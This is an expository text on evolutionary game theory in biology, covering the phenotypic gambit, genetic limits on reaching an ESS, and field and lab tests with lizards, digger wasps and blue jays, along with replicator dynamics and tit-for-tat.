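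If an experimenter sees an animal change its behaviour from one situation to the next, this rules out only those ESS models in which the strategy is unconditional.

### What parents have to pass on

Selection can change behaviour only if the offspring of successful animals tend to behave like them. Biologists measure this tendency by heritability, the share of the variation among individuals that parents pass on predictably. If the animals that breed are 10 per cent more aggressive than the population average, and heritability is 0.3, their offspring will be about 3 per cent more aggressive than that average. Low heritability slows evolution but usually does not change the outcome. A behaviour with low heritability may still have evolved, because selection may already have removed the inherited variation. If every animal in a population has the same rule, any differences in behaviour come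 from circumstances.

Most ESS models assume perfect resemblance, so that Hawks have only Hawk offspring. If *x*ᵢ is the share of animals that play strategy *i*, *F*ᵢ is their payoff and *F* is the population's average payoff, the share changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*F*ᵢ − *F*).

In the replicator equation, a strategy spreads as long as its payoff is above the population average. Hofbauer and two colleagues proved that a population that starts close to an ESS converges to it under this equation.

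Sexual animals do not breed true in this way, because each parent passes on half its genes and the other half come from its mate. George Price had published an equation in 1970 that avoids the assumption by following genes. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, derives it in a form equivalent to

Δ*g* = Cov(*g*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ/*w*) + E(*d*ᵢ*w*ᵢ/*w*).

Here Δ*g* is the change in a gene's frequency from one generation to the next, *g*ᵢ is its frequency within individual *i*, *w*ᵢ is the number of that individual's eggs or sperm that become offspring, and *w* is the population average of *w*ᵢ. The last term accounts for any difference, *d*ᵢ, between the gene's frequency in a parent and in those eggs or sperm. When this term is negligible, as it often is, a gene spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than average. However, an ESS model tracks strategies, and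 a strategy may depend on a combination of genes that parents cannot pass on intact.

### The phenotypic gambit

ESS models link genes to strategies through an assumption that Grafen named the phenotypic gambit in 1984. A phenotype is any observable trait, including behaviour. The modeller proceeds as if each strategy had its own version, or allele, of a single gene, each animal carried one copy of that gene, and mutation produced every strategy often enough for selection to test it. Nobody thinks that birds inherit their threat displays this way. A gambit in chess gives up a pawn early in the hope of a better position, and the modeller similarly accepts unrealistic genetics in the hope of still getting the behaviour right. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013), in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, distinguish this from the behavioural gambit, the assumption that psychological mechanisms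 such as learning do not stop animals from behaving in the best way.

Grafen defended the gambit on practical grounds, because biologists know so little about how genes affect most behaviour that they could hardly build a genetic model of it. Osinga and Marshall point out that the number of phenotypes may increase exponentially with the number of genes, which quickly makes such a model harder to build. Ten genes with two alleles each allow 59,049 genotypes, and a full model would need to specify how each behaves. With the gambit, a researcher can instead predict behaviour from the payoffs of each strategy and then test the prediction by observation. If the prediction fails, the assumptions about genetics, the payoffs or the list of strategies may be wrong.

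Grodwohl and Parker report that some population geneticists objected to the ESS because it covers only selection, although mutation, migration and drift also change gene frequencies. There was also a long dispute over whether selection maximises fitness at all, since mathematicians had shown that a population's average fitness can fall. Grafen thinks average fitness was the wrong test, because biologists who call a trait optimal are comparing an individual's options, not states of the population. The Hawk–Dove game supports him on this point, since Hawks invade a population of Doves even though their spread lowers the average payoff. But Grafen concedes that ESS theory had let biologists work out the consequences of assuming optimality without justifying that assumption. The basic version of his own proof leaves out social behaviour, so it does not justify the assumption for games.

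*The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) calls the gambit "an opening bet" and distinguishes the choice to study traits as adaptations from the belief that selection reliably produces the best ones. Grafen's practical defence supports the choice, but whether the belief is true depends on how stable the environment is, how strong drift is and how genes produce the trait, which vary from case to case.

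*Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* (2012) cites two studies in which the gambit's predictions were wrong. In one of them, Jake Gratten and colleagues studied wild Soay sheep on the Scottish islands of St Kilda. Dark sheep are larger than light ones, and larger sheep tend to do better, so anyone judging by size would have predicted that dark sheep would become more common. Instead, they had become less common over two decades. Gratten's team traced the decline to genes close to the one for coat colour, which parents tend to pass on together with it.

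*Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* (2023) describes the general problem as confounding. A game-theoretic model assumes that the trait itself causes the difference in fitness. That is reasonable in a model, where the modeller decides what causes what, but in a field study another inherited trait may cause the difference.

### When the best strategy cannot breed true

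The gambit can fail under sexual inheritance even when a single gene controls the behaviour. Most animals are diploid, meaning they carry two copies of each gene. If the gene has two alleles, *A* and *a*, there are three genotypes: *AA*, *Aa* and *aa*. Suppose that only the *Aa* animals, the heterozygotes, play the ESS. When two of them mate, each passes on *A* or *a* with equal probability, so on average a quarter of their offspring are *AA*, half are *Aa* and a quarter are *aa*. Even if every animal in a population played the ESS, only about half of the next generation would, so the population could not continue to consist entirely of ESS players.

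Sickle-cell disease is the familiar example. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele have some protection against malaria, whereas people with two copies have a serious blood disease and people with none lack the protection. People with one copy do best where malaria is common, but their genotype cannot breed true, because two parents who each have one copy can have children with two copies or none.

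How much this matters for behaviour depends on what the other two genotypes do. Take the Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, in which the ESS is to play Hawk with probability 0.4. Let *AA* animals always play Dove, *Aa* animals play Hawk with probability 0.4, and *aa* animals always play Hawk. Write *z* for the frequency of allele *a*, and *h* for the average probability of playing Hawk in the whole population. Hawk then earns 2 − 5*h* more than Dove. If animals mate at random, the change in *z* over a generation is

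Δ*z* = *z*(1 − *z*)(2 − 5*h*)*h*′/2*W*,

where *W* is average fitness and *h*′ is the rate at which *h* rises as *a* becomes more common. While *h* is below 0.4, the bracket 2 − 5*h* is positive, and whichever allele makes the population more aggressive spreads. Above 0.4 the bracket is negative, and the allele that makes it less aggressive spreads. Provided that contests make only a modest difference to fitness, *h* therefore moves towards 0.4 from either side.

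In this example, the population as a whole plays Hawk 40 per cent of the time, as the ESS requires, when about 45 per cent of the alleles are *a*. About 30 per cent of the animals are then *AA*, half are *Aa* and 20 per cent are *aa*. Half the population does not play the ESS, but all three genotypes earn 1.2. A field worker who recorded only how often fights turned dangerous would find the frequency that the ESS model predicted.

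Maynard Smith asked in the title of a 1981 paper, "Will a sexual population evolve to an ESS?" In simple contests between two strategies, it usually will, if the available genotypes can produce the average behaviour required for the ESS. But according to the equation, evolution stops, even if the population has not reached an ESS, when one allele disappears or when *h*′ is zero, meaning that a small change in allele frequencies would not alter the average behaviour.

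Suppose that *AA* and *aa* animals always play Dove, and *Aa* animals play Hawk with probability 0.4. At most half the population can be *Aa* under random mating, so Hawk's frequency cannot rise above 0.2. At that frequency, Hawk earns 2.6 and Dove earns 1.6. Selection therefore favours more Hawk behaviour, but no change in the frequencies of *A* and *a* can make it more common.

### New mutations and the streetcar

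A population in this position can still reach the ESS if a mutation adds a third allele, *B*. Suppose that any animal with at least one copy of *B* plays Hawk with probability 0.4. When *B* is rare, its carriers earn 2.0, compared with a population average of 1.8, so *B* spreads. As it replaces the other alleles, *AA* and *aa* animals disappear, and every remaining genotype plays the ESS.

Peter Hammerstein generalised this argument in 1996 as the streetcar theory of evolution. A streetcar stops, and new passengers may get on before it leaves. Similarly, a population may stay for a time at an equilibrium of its present genes, until a new allele sets it moving again. Hammerstein asked where a population could remain despite every kind of mutation that might be expected in the long run. He showed mathematically that phenotypes alone are enough to describe such a final stop, as a fitness maximum,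 a Nash equilibrium or an ESS. His models included traits affected by several genes, and genes whose effects depend on one another, the complications that critics of the gambit had emphasised.

Other theorists had been working towards a similar result. Grodwohl and Parker report that Maynard Smith followed Ilan Eshel's work with Marcus Feldman on when genetic and game-theoretic models agree. Eshel and Feldman examined whether a rare new allele would increase, the same question that underlies the definition of an ESS. In their two-gene models, such an allele increases at first if it brings the population's behaviour closer to the ESS.

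The streetcar argument depends on the right mutations occurring. If *B* changed behaviour only in animals with two copies, it would have almost no effect at first, because nearly all its carriers would have only one copy. Those carriers would play Dove and earn 1.6, less than the average, and *B* would probably vanish before two copies came together. In the sickle-cell case, a rearrangement that put both versions of the gene on one chromosome could let the protected condition breed true. But this would change the genetic system, and models of long-term evolution usually hold the number of genes constant.

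Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, argues that how genotypes map onto phenotypes can change the course of evolution in ways that a purely phenotypic model cannot predict or explain. She doubts that the two kinds of model reliably agree even in the long term. Hammerstein's result identifies where evolution could stop, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular population has reached that point, or that payoffs will stay the same until a useful mutation occurs. The gambit is therefore safest for old traits under steady selection, where many mutations have had time to occur.

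### A mixture of types or a population of randomisers

If 40 per cent of the behaviour in a population is Hawk, the population could consist of 40 per cent lifelong Hawks and 60 per cent lifelong Doves, a mixture of inherited types that biologists call a polymorphism. Or every animal could inherit the same mixed strategy and choose afresh in each contest. Maynard Smith recognised in 1974 that either population would be stable. He drew the same conclusion for the war of attrition, in which each animal might have its own fixed limit or vary its limit from one contest to the next.

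In the simplest models, selection does not favour either arrangement over the other. If a randomising mutant appears among the lifelong Hawks and Doves, it earns 1.2, the same as they do, and its spread does not change the overall frequency of Hawk. Orzack, Hines and Gomulkiewicz (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, call such models degenerate because the models predict only the mixture in the whole population. Fisher's sex ratio is another example, since all mothers might produce sons and daughters equally, or half might produce only sons and the other half only daughters.

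The arrangements are not always equivalent in small populations. An animal cannot fight itself, so in a population of ten with four lifelong Hawks, each Hawk faces three other Hawks and six Doves and gets an average payoff of 1.67. Each Dove faces four Hawks and five other Doves and averages 1.11. Hawk and Dove do equally well only when five of the ten animals are Hawks. Chance also changes the number of each type from one generation to the next. Orzack and colleagues found that finite population size can both favor and hinder the evolution of a single shared strategy, and that neither effect is generally larger, so they simulated the process. A single ESS took over much less often than earlier work had reported, and how often depended on population size, how individuals competed and which strategies were present at the start.

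Hofbauer and his colleagues showed that with three or more strategies, a mixture of types can be stable without being an ESS. A population of lifelong types might then return to the same proportions after a disturbance, even though a population of animals that each randomised in those proportions would not keep out every mutant. Lifelong types may also be easier to recognise. If an animal's colour shows that it always fights, rivals can avoid it, but they cannot predict the next move of an animal that randomises each time.

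Researchers can tell the two arrangements apart by following known individuals and their relatives. In a polymorphism, individuals show lasting differences that run in families, whereas under individual mixing the same animal does both things. A conditional rule can look like either. Suppose every male inherits the rule "fight if large, sneak if small", and size depends on food. Fighters and sneakers would then differ for life, even though they all had the same strategy. Fighters could also have more offspring than sneakers without the sneakers dying out, because a small male that fought would have even fewer. In a stable polymorphism, by contrast, the types must have equal fitness, or equal average fitness if their frequencies fluctuate.

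### Three inherited types of lizard

Side-blotched lizards in California come close to what the phenotypic gambit assumes. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively published a study of them in 1996, which *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) uses as an opening example. The lizards mature in a year. Orange-throated males are the most aggressive and hold large territories, while blue-throated males fight less and hold smaller ones. Males with yellow-striped throats have no territory and resemble receptive females, which lets them sneak matings.

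Sinervo and Lively studied a 250-metre-long sandstone outcrop from 1990 to 1995. They marked the adults, mapped their home ranges from daily sightings and recorded between 62 and 127 males a year from 1991. To estimate a male's fitness, they counted the females that lived only within his range and added his share of the females whose ranges overlapped several males' ranges. They also collected the females' eggs, released the hatchlings and checked which survived to maturity the following year. The heritability of throat colour was 0.96, so a male's colour was almost entirely predictable from his parents.

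Blue males were common in 1991, orange males in 1992 and yellow males in 1993 and 1994, and by 1995 blue males were common again. The effects of neighbours on a male's access to females may explain these changes. In 1992, a blue male lost exclusive access to 0.11 females for each orange neighbour. That year, a yellow male gained exclusive access to 0.23 females for each orange neighbour, plus a share equivalent to another 0.54. A blue male gained 0.25 shared females for each yellow neighbour. Orange therefore beats blue, yellow beats orange and blue beats yellow, as in rock-paper-scissors.

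Like Haigh's game with three strategies, such a game need not have an ESS. Hofbauer and his colleagues showed that when the wins and losses balance exactly, the population repeats the same cycle forever. Sinervo and Lively's model, with payoffs estimated in the field, predicted oscillations, which they observed. This is a success for the phenotypic approach, although six years at one site cover only about one cycle. The number of females on a male's range is also an indirect measure of how many offspring he fathers, particularly for yellow males, which mate furtively.

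The heritability of 0.96 applies to throat colour. It shows that a male inherits his type, but it does not measure how flexibly he behaves within that type. An orange male might still chase some intruders and ignore others. The lizards suit a model of fixed strategies because colour predicts broadly how a male seeks mates.

### Wasps that both dig and enter

An individual great golden digger wasp seems to use two strategies, sometimes digging her own burrow and sometimes entering one that another wasp has dug. She lays an egg in the underground burrow, which is stocked with paralysed katydids, relatives of crickets. Entering saves the work of digging, and many burrows are empty because their owners have abandoned them, for example after ants got in. But an entering wasp does not seem to distinguish abandoned burrows from those still in use. If the owner is still using the burrow, both females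 may bring in prey until they meet and fight, and only one of them lays an egg on the shared store.

The success of entering existing burrows depends on how many wasps do it, as a mixed ESS requires. When few wasps enter, they have plenty of abandoned burrows to use. As more enter, vacant burrows become scarcer and an entering wasp is more likely to end up sharing. At some frequency of entering, digging and entering should be equally successful.

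Jane Brockmann, Grafen and Richard Dawkins tested this prediction in 1979 with records of individually marked females in New Hampshire and Michigan. They measured success as eggs laid per unit of time, counting all the hours that followed from each decision, including those wasted on burrows that failed. Their first model treated founding a nest and joining another wasp as the alternatives, and it did not fit. They then reasoned that a wasp chooses to enter a burrow and that joining another wasp is only one possible result, so the alternatives in their revised model were digging and entering. In New Hampshire, digging brought 0.96 eggs per 100 hours and entering brought 0.84, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The Michigan wasps did not fit the revised model either.

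The same female would dig on one occasion and enter on another, rather than doing only one for life, which counts against a polymorphism like the lizards'. But we can't infer what a wasp inherits from the equal success of digging and entering. It might inherit a set probability of entering, a rule that depends on how many burrows it comes across, or a rule that changes with its own successes and failures. Each could produce similar rates of egg-laying in New Hampshire, yet they would lead to different behaviour if someone suddenly added or removed empty burrows.

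## What it means to assume short-sightedness

In New Hampshire, digger wasps laid eggs about as fast whether they dug burrows or entered existing ones, and no wasp had to look ahead for this to happen. In *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, Potochnik quotes the economist George Mailath describing the participants in evolutionary games as "myopic and unsophisticated players". Myopic, or short-sighted, can mean three things here. Natural selection is short-sighted because it favours whatever succeeds now, even if everyone does worse once it has spread. An animal is short-sighted if it ignores how its behaviour will affect what others do later. It is also short-sighted if it undervalues a reward merely because it comes late. Every ESS model assumes that selection is short-sighted, but this does not imply that the animals are, or that they behave as if they were.

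### Selection one generation at a time

For a game with only two strategies, the replicator equation takes a simpler form, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, use to classify what can happen. In the Hawk–Dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, the share *x* of Hawks changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 5*x*).

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) measures the variation available to selection, and is zero when everyone plays the same strategy. The last factor is a Hawk's advantage over a Dove, which disappears when Hawks reach 40 per cent of the population.

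The process is easy to follow by hand if generations do not overlap. Suppose that each animal leaves four offspring plus its average payoff from contests, and that 10 per cent of a large population are Hawks. Hawks then average a payoff of 3.3 and Doves 1.8. Per hundred animals, the 10 Hawks leave 73 offspring and the 90 Doves leave 522, so Hawks make up 73/595, or 12.3 per cent, of the next generation. Repeating the calculation for later generations gives the following figures.

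| Generation | Hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 3.30 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 12.3% | 3.14 | 1.75 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 14.8% | 2.96 | 1.70 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 2.78 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 33.6% | 1.65 | 1.33 | 1.43 |

If a population starts with 90 per cent Hawks, their share falls to 78, 67 and then 59 per cent. The share approaches 40 per cent whether it starts above or below that level. Each step depends only on the payoffs in the current generation. The average payoff in the table falls at every step, but the calculation includes no penalty to Hawks for this decline.

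### Stability with and without an ESS

Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the replicator equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* to find out whether a population returns to an ESS after a disturbance. They proved that it does, apart from borderline cases, if births and deaths happen continuously. The population may not return if generations are separate.

Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors. Each strategy earns 1 against the strategy it beats, −1 against the one that beats it, and −*ε* against itself, where *ε* is a small positive number. Playing each strategy a third of the time is an ESS. In continuous time, a population disturbed from this mix slowly spirals back to it. With separate generations, the population takes a step in the direction that the payoffs favoured at the start of the generation, and that direction is out of date by the time the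 offspring compete. A straight step along the tangent to a circle lands outside the circle, so if the inward pull is weak, the population moves further out each generation.

How much this matters depends on how far the population moves in each generation. In Taylor and Jonker's version, an animal's number of offspring is one plus its payoff, so a single generation of contests can change the population drastically, and the ESS fails their test of stability whatever the value of *ε*. If the number of offspring is instead ten plus the payoff, then by the same algebra the ESS is stable once *ε* exceeds about 0.05. The Hawk–Dove population above doesn't have this problem, because with two strategies it can only move back and forth along a line.

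Taylor and Jonker also showed that a mixture of lifelong types can be stable without being an ESS. Their game has three strategies, called X, Y and Z here.

| | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Y | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 4 | 3 |

When about 43 per cent of the population play X, 31 per cent play Y and 26 per cent play Z, all three strategies earn 2.46. A mutant that plays X with probability 18/35 and Y with probability 17/35 also earns 2.46 against the residents, so the tie-break applies. The resident mixture earns 2.24 against such mutants, while the mutants earn 2.26 against each other, so the mixture narrowly fails the tie-break.

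Yet a population of lifelong X, Y and Z animals returns to that mixture. If extra X and Y animals arrive in the ratio 18 to 17, they do slightly better as a group than the residents. But the Y animals gain at the expense of the X animals, so the group soon loses the composition that gave it its advantage. The increase in Y animals then favours Z, the increase in Z favours X, and the population spirals back to the mixture. Taylor and Jonker remarked that the group could keep its advantage only if the Y animals passed some of their fitness to the X animals. An animal that plays both strategies makes this transfer automatically, so the mixture is safe only if each animal inherits a single strategy.

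### Whether evolution reaches an ESS

Mutants can't invade an ESS, but evolution may not lead a population to it from elsewhere. Theorists test for this separately when a trait varies by degrees, as body size and nesting date do. *W*(*x*′, *x*) is the fitness of a rare mutant with trait value *x*′ among residents with value *x*. The selection gradient is the rate at which *W* rises as *x*′ increases from *x*. A value *x*\* is convergence stable if the gradient is positive just below it and negative just above it, so that small mutations towards *x*\* spread from either side. Leimar and McNamara regard a trait value as a realistic endpoint only if it is both an ESS and convergence stable.

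An invented example shows that an ESS need not be convergence stable. Suppose that a bird does best by nesting on 1 May if its neighbours do, but that if they nest late, it does best by nesting 1.5 times as many days late. When every bird nests on 1 May, no mutant does better, so 1 May is an ESS. But if the population nests two days late, the best date is three days late. Slightly later mutants spread, which makes the best date later still, and the population moves further from the ESS. If birds instead do best by nesting half as many days late as their neighbours, selection returns the population to 1 May, which is then convergence stable as well as an ESS. The ESS of the Hawk–Dove game is also convergence stable. When the trait is the probability *p* of playing Hawk, the gradient is 2 − 5*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.4 and negative when it is above.

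Passing a test close to the ESS doesn't show what happens further away. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, argue that biologists who look only for an ESS can badly misjudge where evolution leads, even when a game has only one ESS. Their main case is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised in 1991 to explain honest signals between animals whose interests partly conflict.

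A chick is either needy or healthy, and its parent cannot see which. The chick may beg, which lowers its own fitness, and the parent then keeps a piece of food or gives it up. Suppose the food adds 0.9 to the fitness of a needy chick and 0.6 to that of a healthy one, and giving it up lowers the parent's fitness by 0.4. Because parent and chick share half their genes, effects on one count at half their value for the other. The parent should feed a needy chick, since half of 0.9 is more than 0.4, but not a healthy one, since half of 0.6 is less. A healthy chick should still take the food if it can, since 0.6 is more than half of 0.4. Honest begging can be an ESS only if begging lowers the chick's fitness by between 0.4 and 0.7, by the condition given in *The Limits of ESS Methodology* (Huttegger and Zollman 2010). Within that range, begging for the food benefits a needy chick on balance but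 not a healthy one.

This explains why honest begging would last. But when Huttegger and Zollman applied the replicator equation to random starting populations, fewer than 20 per cent reached honest begging in some cases with a conflict of interest. Most instead ended in states where chicks never beg and parents ignore begging. These states are not ESSs, for much the same reason that Retaliator is not. If no chick begs, a parent that would respond to begging behaves like one that would not, so selection favours neither. Still, populations that come near these states stay near them.

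When begging reduces chicks' fitness too little to keep begging honest, another outcome is possible, in which needy chicks always beg, healthy ones sometimes do, and parents sometimes give. This is not an ESS either, so a biologist who listed only the ESSs would miss it, but nearby populations spiral towards it. Huttegger and Zollman found that more starting populations seem to evolve towards it than towards honest begging in comparable cases.

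Perfect communication may not evolve even when the two sides have no conflict. In a game with three equally likely situations, three signals and three responses, both sides benefit whenever the response fits the situation. Every ESS of this game has perfect communication, but about 5 per cent of starting populations ended with one signal covering two of the situations.

These percentages are calculated as if all starting populations were equally likely, but in reality some were more likely than others. Hungry chicks may have made more noise than fed ones before any parent responded to it, and such a population would start closer to honest begging than most. So although the 20 per cent figure shows that being the only ESS is not enough to make an outcome likely, it is not an estimate of how often honest begging evolves.

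### Behaviour that never settles

Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, went further and argued that much social behaviour is never at equilibrium. They illustrated this with a game between an actor, such as a male bird in a territory, and a reactor, such as a female deciding how much effort to put into breeding. When the actor is present, effort *x* gives the reactor a payoff of *x* − *x*², which is highest at 0.5. The actor's payoff is *x*, so it always gains when the reactor puts in more effort. If the reactor knows whether the actor is there, the game has an equilibrium at an effort of 0.5.

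In a more realistic version, the reactor has to recognise the actor by its appearance. Enquist and his colleagues simulated 100 actors and 100 reactors for 15,000 generations, with mutations that changed the actors' appearance and the reactors' response to each appearance. The equilibrium survived only when actors had a single possible appearance. With two or more, appearances kept replacing each other, and as their number grew, the actors extracted more effort from the reactors. Selection cannot correct a response to an appearance that no actor currently has, so such responses change at random and some become too strong. A mutant actor that provokes an overly strong response spreads, selection then weakens that response, and another appearance takes over. The manipulation decreased but did not end when the reactor's list of separate responses was replaced with a small artificial neural network,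 which responds similarly to similar appearances.

Enquist and colleagues gave three conditions for this kind of instability: new strategies keep arising, one animal decides after observing the other, and their interests conflict. The sex-ratio game is stable because a mother usually settles her offspring's sex before they meet anyone who could influence the decision.

Their best evidence is an experiment on fruit flies that William Rice published in 1996. He let males evolve while preventing the females they mated with from evolving in response. After 30 to 40 generations, the males were better at mating with females that had already mated and at securing paternity, and females exposed to them died at a higher rate. Since the males gained while the females stayed the same, the two sexes had not been at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing alone.

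The argument is harder to apply to displays in the wild. Before each breeding attempt, a male black wheatear, which weighs about 40 grams, carries one to two kilograms of stones in front of his mate. This could be a reliable sign of his quality, as an equilibrium model would suggest, or an exaggerated form of nest building that stimulates her to breed sooner than is best for her. The two explanations are hard to separate because the female's best response is difficult to measure. Enquist and his colleagues accepted that game theory has succeeded in a number of conflicts. They showed that an equilibrium can fail to form, but not how often this happens in nature.

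### What the ESS is still good for

The ESS was designed to identify where evolution could stop, and for that purpose it is useful that the definition doesn't depend on how a population gets there. Following a population's course requires assumptions about how payoffs affect growth, which mutations occur and how they combine. Leimar and McNamara present the search for stable endpoints as a way to avoid specifying the genetics in detail. Taylor and Jonker made a similar point about their own equation, which uses the simplest possible rule for population growth, and expected biologists to keep using the ESS in practice. They added that the ESS is easy to calculate and that the biological games known at the time had enough ESSs to account for what people had observed. They also noted that many of those games had only two strategies, in which case the ESS agrees with their own notion of stability.

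A different equation would not remove the difficulty. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that every reasonable process of adjustment fails to reach a Nash equilibrium in some games. But they also report that if an ESS uses every available strategy, then under the replicator equation it attracts every population in which all the strategies are present. Hawk–Dove has such an ESS, so the static test is enough there. The test becomes risky when a game has several resting points, or when one animal responds to another and some responses go unused. Huttegger and Zollman object only to treating a list of ESSs as a list of everything that might evolve, and this seems right.

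### Tit-for-tat and later gains

If payoffs measure the full effect on lifetime reproduction, they already include what happens later, so an animal may do what is best in the long run without considering the long run. But Potochnik points out that modellers often use the immediate result of an encounter as the payoff instead. The main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's payoff.

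| | partner cooperates | partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so two animals that meet once should both defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton argued in 1981 that cooperation can last if the same two animals play repeatedly and respond to each other. They made tit-for-tat famous. An animal using this very simple response rule cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

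Let *w* be the probability that another round follows the present one. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and each expects

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

A mutant that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Tit-for-tat does at least as well when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/2.

A mutant that alternates between defecting and cooperating is harder to resist. Tit-for-tat copies its opponent's previous move, so the mutant gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a total of 5/(1 − *w*²). Tit-for-tat earns 3/(1 − *w*) against itself, which is at least as much when 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, or *w* ≥ 2/3. If *w* is 0.6, for example, tit-for-tat earns 7.5 against itself, while a constant defector earns 6.5 against it and an alternator earns 7.8.

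No other mutant needs checking. A tit-for-tat player's next move depends only on its partner's last move, so the partner always faces a player that is either about to cooperate or about to defect. A best reply can therefore make the same choice each time it faces the same condition. If it cooperates when the tit-for-tat player is about to cooperate, the pair will cooperate for ever. If it defects, it must then either defect again, which leads to constant defection, or cooperate, which leads to alternation.

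With *w* = 0.9, an average of ten rounds, the totals are as follows.

| | against tit-for-tat | against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defection | 14 | 10 |

Over the whole sequence, defecting is no longer the better choice against every partner. The best response to either strategy is to play the same one, so which strategy takes over depends on how common each is at the start. When tit-for-tat players are rare, they score 9 while constant defectors score 10, but they spread once they make up more than about 6 per cent of the population.

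Even so, tit-for-tat is not an ESS. Tit-for-tat and an animal that always cooperates each earn 30 against the other, and each also earns 30 against its own kind. The two strategies therefore tie even on the tie-break, as Retaliator and Mouse did. Huttegger and Zollman describe strategies that mutants can join but not displace as neutrally stable. Here, unconditional cooperators can accumulate by drift, and a constant defector earns 50 from each one it meets. Once these cooperators exceed four ninths of a population that otherwise plays tit-for-tat, a rare defector earns more than 30 on average and can invade.

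Mistakes cause a different problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, its partner copies the defection, and the two then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another mistake changes the pattern. *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence* (2017) names more forgiving rules, including a generous version of tit-for-tat, that do better when mistakes are common.

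Still, the calculation shows how little foresight cooperation requires. A tit-for-tat player gives up 2 units now and gains more later, but it only has to remember its partner's last move. It does not need to look several moves ahead or try to shape what its partner learns. Selection is equally short-sighted in this model, but it acts on whole sequences of rounds because these determine how many offspring an animal leaves. If animals could inherit only a fixed action, either cooperating or defecting, the defectors would win. Inheriting a response rule changes the outcome, even though selection works the same way.

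An animal may instead inherit a learning rule. If the rule strengthens whatever behaviour brings the larger immediate reward, the animal will learn to defect against tit-for-tat, because defecting always earns a larger reward in the current round. Whether the animal learns behaviour that leads to later gains would then depend on how much weight the rule gives to later rewards.

### Blue jays and delayed food

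Many animals discount delayed rewards, giving them very little weight. In experiments that offer a small amount of food now or a larger amount later, they strongly prefer the immediate food, and some estimates suggest that the first second of delay removes as much as half the value of a reward. The same algebra gives the effect on cooperation if *w* stands for the weight an animal gives to the next round's reward instead of the probability that the round takes place. An animal with *w* below one half would defect against tit-for-tat even if it were certain to meet the same partner for years.

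Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002) tested this with captive blue jays in *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They put sixteen birds into eight pairs, each with a subject that chose freely and a "stooge" trained to hop to whichever perch a light indicated. The two birds sat in adjoining V-shaped compartments and could see each other only after both had hopped forward to a front perch. Hopping to the perch nearer the partner counted as cooperating, and hopping to the other counted as defecting. The subject received four food pellets if both cooperated, six if it alone defected, two if both defected and none if it alone cooperated. The stooge always received two pellets.

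A computer made the stooge play either tit-for-tat or constant defection. The experimenters also varied when the subject could eat. Pellets either dropped into its cup after every play or accumulated in a transparent box, out of reach, until the bird had played four times. When the food accumulated, defecting no longer brought it sooner. The plays in each group of four came five seconds apart, with 345 seconds before the next group. Before each test, the experimenters used different payoffs to train the subject to cooperate at least 80 per cent of the time. It then played 1,000 free rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma over five to seven days. Each subject went through all four combinations of stooge strategy and food delivery.

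Against a constant defector, cooperation fell towards zero in both conditions, which was the best response. Against tit-for-tat, it stayed high when the food accumulated but declined on average when the birds could eat at once. Three of the eight jays in that last condition continued to cooperate, and the other five gradually stopped. In a long series against tit-for-tat, a bird that always cooperates gets four pellets a round, one that alternates gets three, and one that always defects gets about two. A jay that switched to constant defection therefore roughly halved its earnings. The jays lived in the apparatus and got their food there, with a supplement only on days when they had earned too little.

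With these payoffs, tit-for-tat resists both constant defection and alternation when *w* is at least one half. If a single second of delay can halve the value of food, a delay of at least five seconds puts *w* below one half, and we should expect defection. The results fit this explanation, but they do not show that the cooperating jays were playing tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player would always defect after a round in which it had cooperated and the stooge had defected. After such rounds, the jays cooperated again 59 per cent of the time when food accumulated and 50 per cent when it did not.

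The experimenters' later analysis makes the role of discounting less clear. Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2006), in *Effects of temporal clumping and payoff accumulation on impulsiveness and cooperation*, found that the jays were about equally cooperative on the first play of each group of four, whether or not the food accumulated. The difference came from the next three plays, when cooperation dropped sharply among birds that could eat immediately. The birds may have forgotten over the long gap what their partner was doing, and fallen back on the cooperation they had learned in training. Or they may have treated each group as a short game with a known end. Stephens and colleagues admitted they had no convincing explanation.

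A bird that planned for each group of four plays separately would have cooperated three times against tit-for-tat when the food accumulated, then defected on the last play, earning 18 pellets in the first group instead of 16. The jays' cooperation did not fall markedly on the fourth play. Nor did accumulation make them patient in general. In a separate choice between one pellet soon and three pellets later, accumulation made a difference only when the choices came in quick succession, and even then the birds were roughly indifferent between the two.

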